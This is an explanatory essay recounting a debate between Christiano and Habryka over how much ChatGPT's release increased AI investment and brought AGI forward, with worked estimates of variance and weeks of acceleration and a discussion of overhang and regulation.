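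The filings also show how much OpenAI already wanted a successful product. Mira Murati, who then ran its applied AI and partnerships, wrote in her notes that the company's most-cited goal for 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft needed to see this to justify its next investment. The Decoder reported that the revenue forecast for that year was only in the low tens of millions of dollars. Even if OpenAI had shelved ChatGPT, it would have had a strong reason to keep looking for a popular product.

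Christiano doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised even OpenAI's valuation by $10 billion. Investors had valued the company at nearly $20 billion in a 2021 share sale and at about $29 billion in the January 2023 talks. The increase was a little over $9 billion, and some of it must have come from GPT-4 and OpenAI's other products. Habryka answered that he had never meant investment in OpenAI alone. He expected most of the money to be spent inside Google and across the rest of the industry.

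He then explained his figure in steps:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, counting spending inside large companies.
2. The total varies by about 50 per cent from year to year.
3. About half of that variation depends on which products succeed, which gives $50 billion to $125 billion.
4. ChatGPT would have to account for 8 to 20 per cent of this amount to be worth $10 billion.

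Habryka thought this share was reasonable for the most successful AI product so far. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment. He said he would probably agree that ChatGPT increased a total of that size by 2 to 5 per cent, which is equivalent to $10 billion.

Another participant thought the total was too high. If four large companies each invested $50 billion, and each employee cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, each company would be paying for about 55,000 people to work on AI, out of a total workforce of only about 100,000 to 200,000. This participant guessed that the large companies would spend about $50 billion between them. An extra $10 billion would be 20 per cent of that, so participants who agreed on the dollar amount could still disagree about how large the effect was.

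Christiano's more basic objection was that someone else would have prompted much of the same investment. He suggested asking how many dollars ChatGPT moved forward, and by how long. If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom in March 2023, ChatGPT brought spending forward by about 15 weeks. That is a much smaller effect than adding $10 billion that would otherwise never have been spent.

### Why the effects seem to add up to too much

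Christiano also thought Habryka's way of assigning credit could not work if applied consistently. Investment in AI also depended on the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising success of the transformer and many other things. He argued that if each gets credit for a very large effect, the effects add up to far more than the total variation to explain.

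He later corrected this argument in Habryka's favour. Independent effects can offset each other, because some raise investment while others lower it. Suppose two independent factors each raise or lower investment by $10 billion with equal probability. The combined effect is +$20 billion a quarter of the time, −$20 billion a quarter of the time and zero otherwise. The standard deviation, or typical size of the variation, is about $14 billion rather than $20 billion.

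What adds up is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. For 100 independent factors of $10 billion each, the calculation is:

total standard deviation = √(100 × 10²) = √10,000 = 100, in billions of dollars

A hundred separate factors can therefore each move investment by $10 billion while the total typically varies by only $100 billion. Each factor explains 1 per cent of the variance, although its effect is 10 per cent of the standard deviation.

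The correction makes Habryka's estimate easier to defend. He had treated $50 billion to $125 billion as a fixed total of variation to be divided among products. If these figures are standard deviations, a $10 billion effect explains only 0.6 to 4 per cent of the variance, not 8 to 20 per cent. Habryka agreed that he had also been thinking about the mathematics slightly wrongly.

But real causes are not independent. ChatGPT needed GPT-3.5, which needed OpenAI, which needed Microsoft's computers. Another participant pointed out that when several things are all necessary, the effects of removing each one can correctly add up to more than the total. If two people found a company that neither would have started alone, removing either founder removes the whole company, so their separate effects add up to twice its value. The same could be true of OpenAI's early work on RLHF and the decisions of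 Google's leaders, if extra spending by Google required both.

ChatGPT could therefore have had a large effect even if other things did too. But the correction doesn't show that the effect was $10 billion, because it gives no information about who would have replaced ChatGPT.

### From dollars to weeks

Both men cared about money mainly because it could bring forward AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Their guesses were:

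| Whose guess | Change considered | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2 to 5 per cent more investment in a single year | Less than 1 week |
| Christiano | 2 to 5 per cent more investment in total | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |

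The single-year figure is easy to check roughly. If progress were proportional to spending, 2 to 5 per cent more money in one year would produce an extra 1 to 2.6 weeks of progress. The actual gain would be smaller because each additional dollar buys less progress than the one before.

Habryka's estimate was higher for two reasons. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would be spent more directly on AGI than most AI funding is, and so would speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly affected competition between companies. Multiplying Christiano's 1 to 4 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which covers Habryka's whole range. The multiplier, which Habryka described as very uncertain, could therefore explain most of their disagreement. When he later read that ChatGPT had set a growth record for a consumer product, he raised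 his estimate of its impact by half.

ChatGPT's effect is also limited by how soon another product would have replaced it. Suppose that ChatGPT started a boom in which AI progressed 20 per cent faster, and that GPT-4 would have started the same boom 15 weeks later. Without ChatGPT, AI would have fallen behind by 3 weeks of progress at the old speed, which takes 2.5 weeks to make up at the new one. If the boom doubled the speed of progress, the delay would be 7.5 weeks. For the delay to be 8 to 16 weeks, either a replacement must have been much further away, or ChatGPT must have changed something lasting, such as how many companies compete to build AGI. Habryka was worried about that kind of change.

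Christiano's guess about his own work is separate from the effect of ChatGPT. He thought he had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020; 0.3 per cent of those four years is about four days. He guessed that this put him among the 100 people who had sped up AI most, but not among the top ten. He called all these figures wild guesses, and he had a reason to defend the work he was assessing.

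### Would a later release have been safer?

Habryka worried more about who would be competing than about the weeks themselves. He thought Google and Microsoft were much less careful than the leading AGI laboratories, which had so far had a good deal of independence. He also expected regulation to be harder to pass if both companies were investing heavily in AI.

Another participant thought the opposite could happen. Large companies sometimes support rules that they can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't, and a sudden series of impressive AI products might make the public want regulation. Later events don't clearly favour either view. Kanchwala (2026), in *ChatGPT Turns 4*, reports that Altman marked the chatbot's fourth anniversary by calling for limits on AI capabilities and stronger safety standards. But a company leader's support for limits isn't a law, and he might have called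 for them even if the release had come later.

Christiano accepted that someone could reasonably see the release as a very destructive decision by OpenAI. But he argued that holding back useful methods such as RLHF also has a downside, which he called an overhang. If AI systems are hard to use, people underestimate what they can do, and investment grows slowly while the underlying models continue to improve. When people notice, they invest more quickly and progress is more abrupt, leaving less time to respond. For the same reason, he preferred a world in which training the first AI able to transform society costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion. If developers are still spending little when AI becomes dangerous, they have more room to increase spending suddenly.

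He also expected most effective safety research to happen once researchers have nearly dangerous systems, because they can then study the failures directly. On this view, extra months before that point are worth less. He wrote that so little work was reducing the risks from AI in 2018 that bringing public awareness forward by a week would have done no major harm and might have helped.

ChatGPT's reception is some evidence for the overhang. GPT-3.5 had finished training in early 2022, but the public hardly noticed until OpenAI released a free chatbot in November. People would have been more surprised if the first such chatbot they used had been GPT-4. Still, the argument is strongest for long delays. GPT-4 came 15 weeks after ChatGPT, and models could not have improved enough in that time to make the shock very large. A delay of that length would also have given safety researchers and governments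 only a little more time.

The overhang argument also assumes that models would keep improving at close to their usual speed without public attention. If slow sales had left OpenAI unable to pay for larger models, there would have been less unseen progress for people to discover later. Microsoft's plans suggest that funding would have continued for at least a while. Christiano thought that an overhang cancels most of the benefit of delay, but not all of it. Habryka could therefore still be partly right, especially if the earlier release brought in companies that would otherwise have stayed out.
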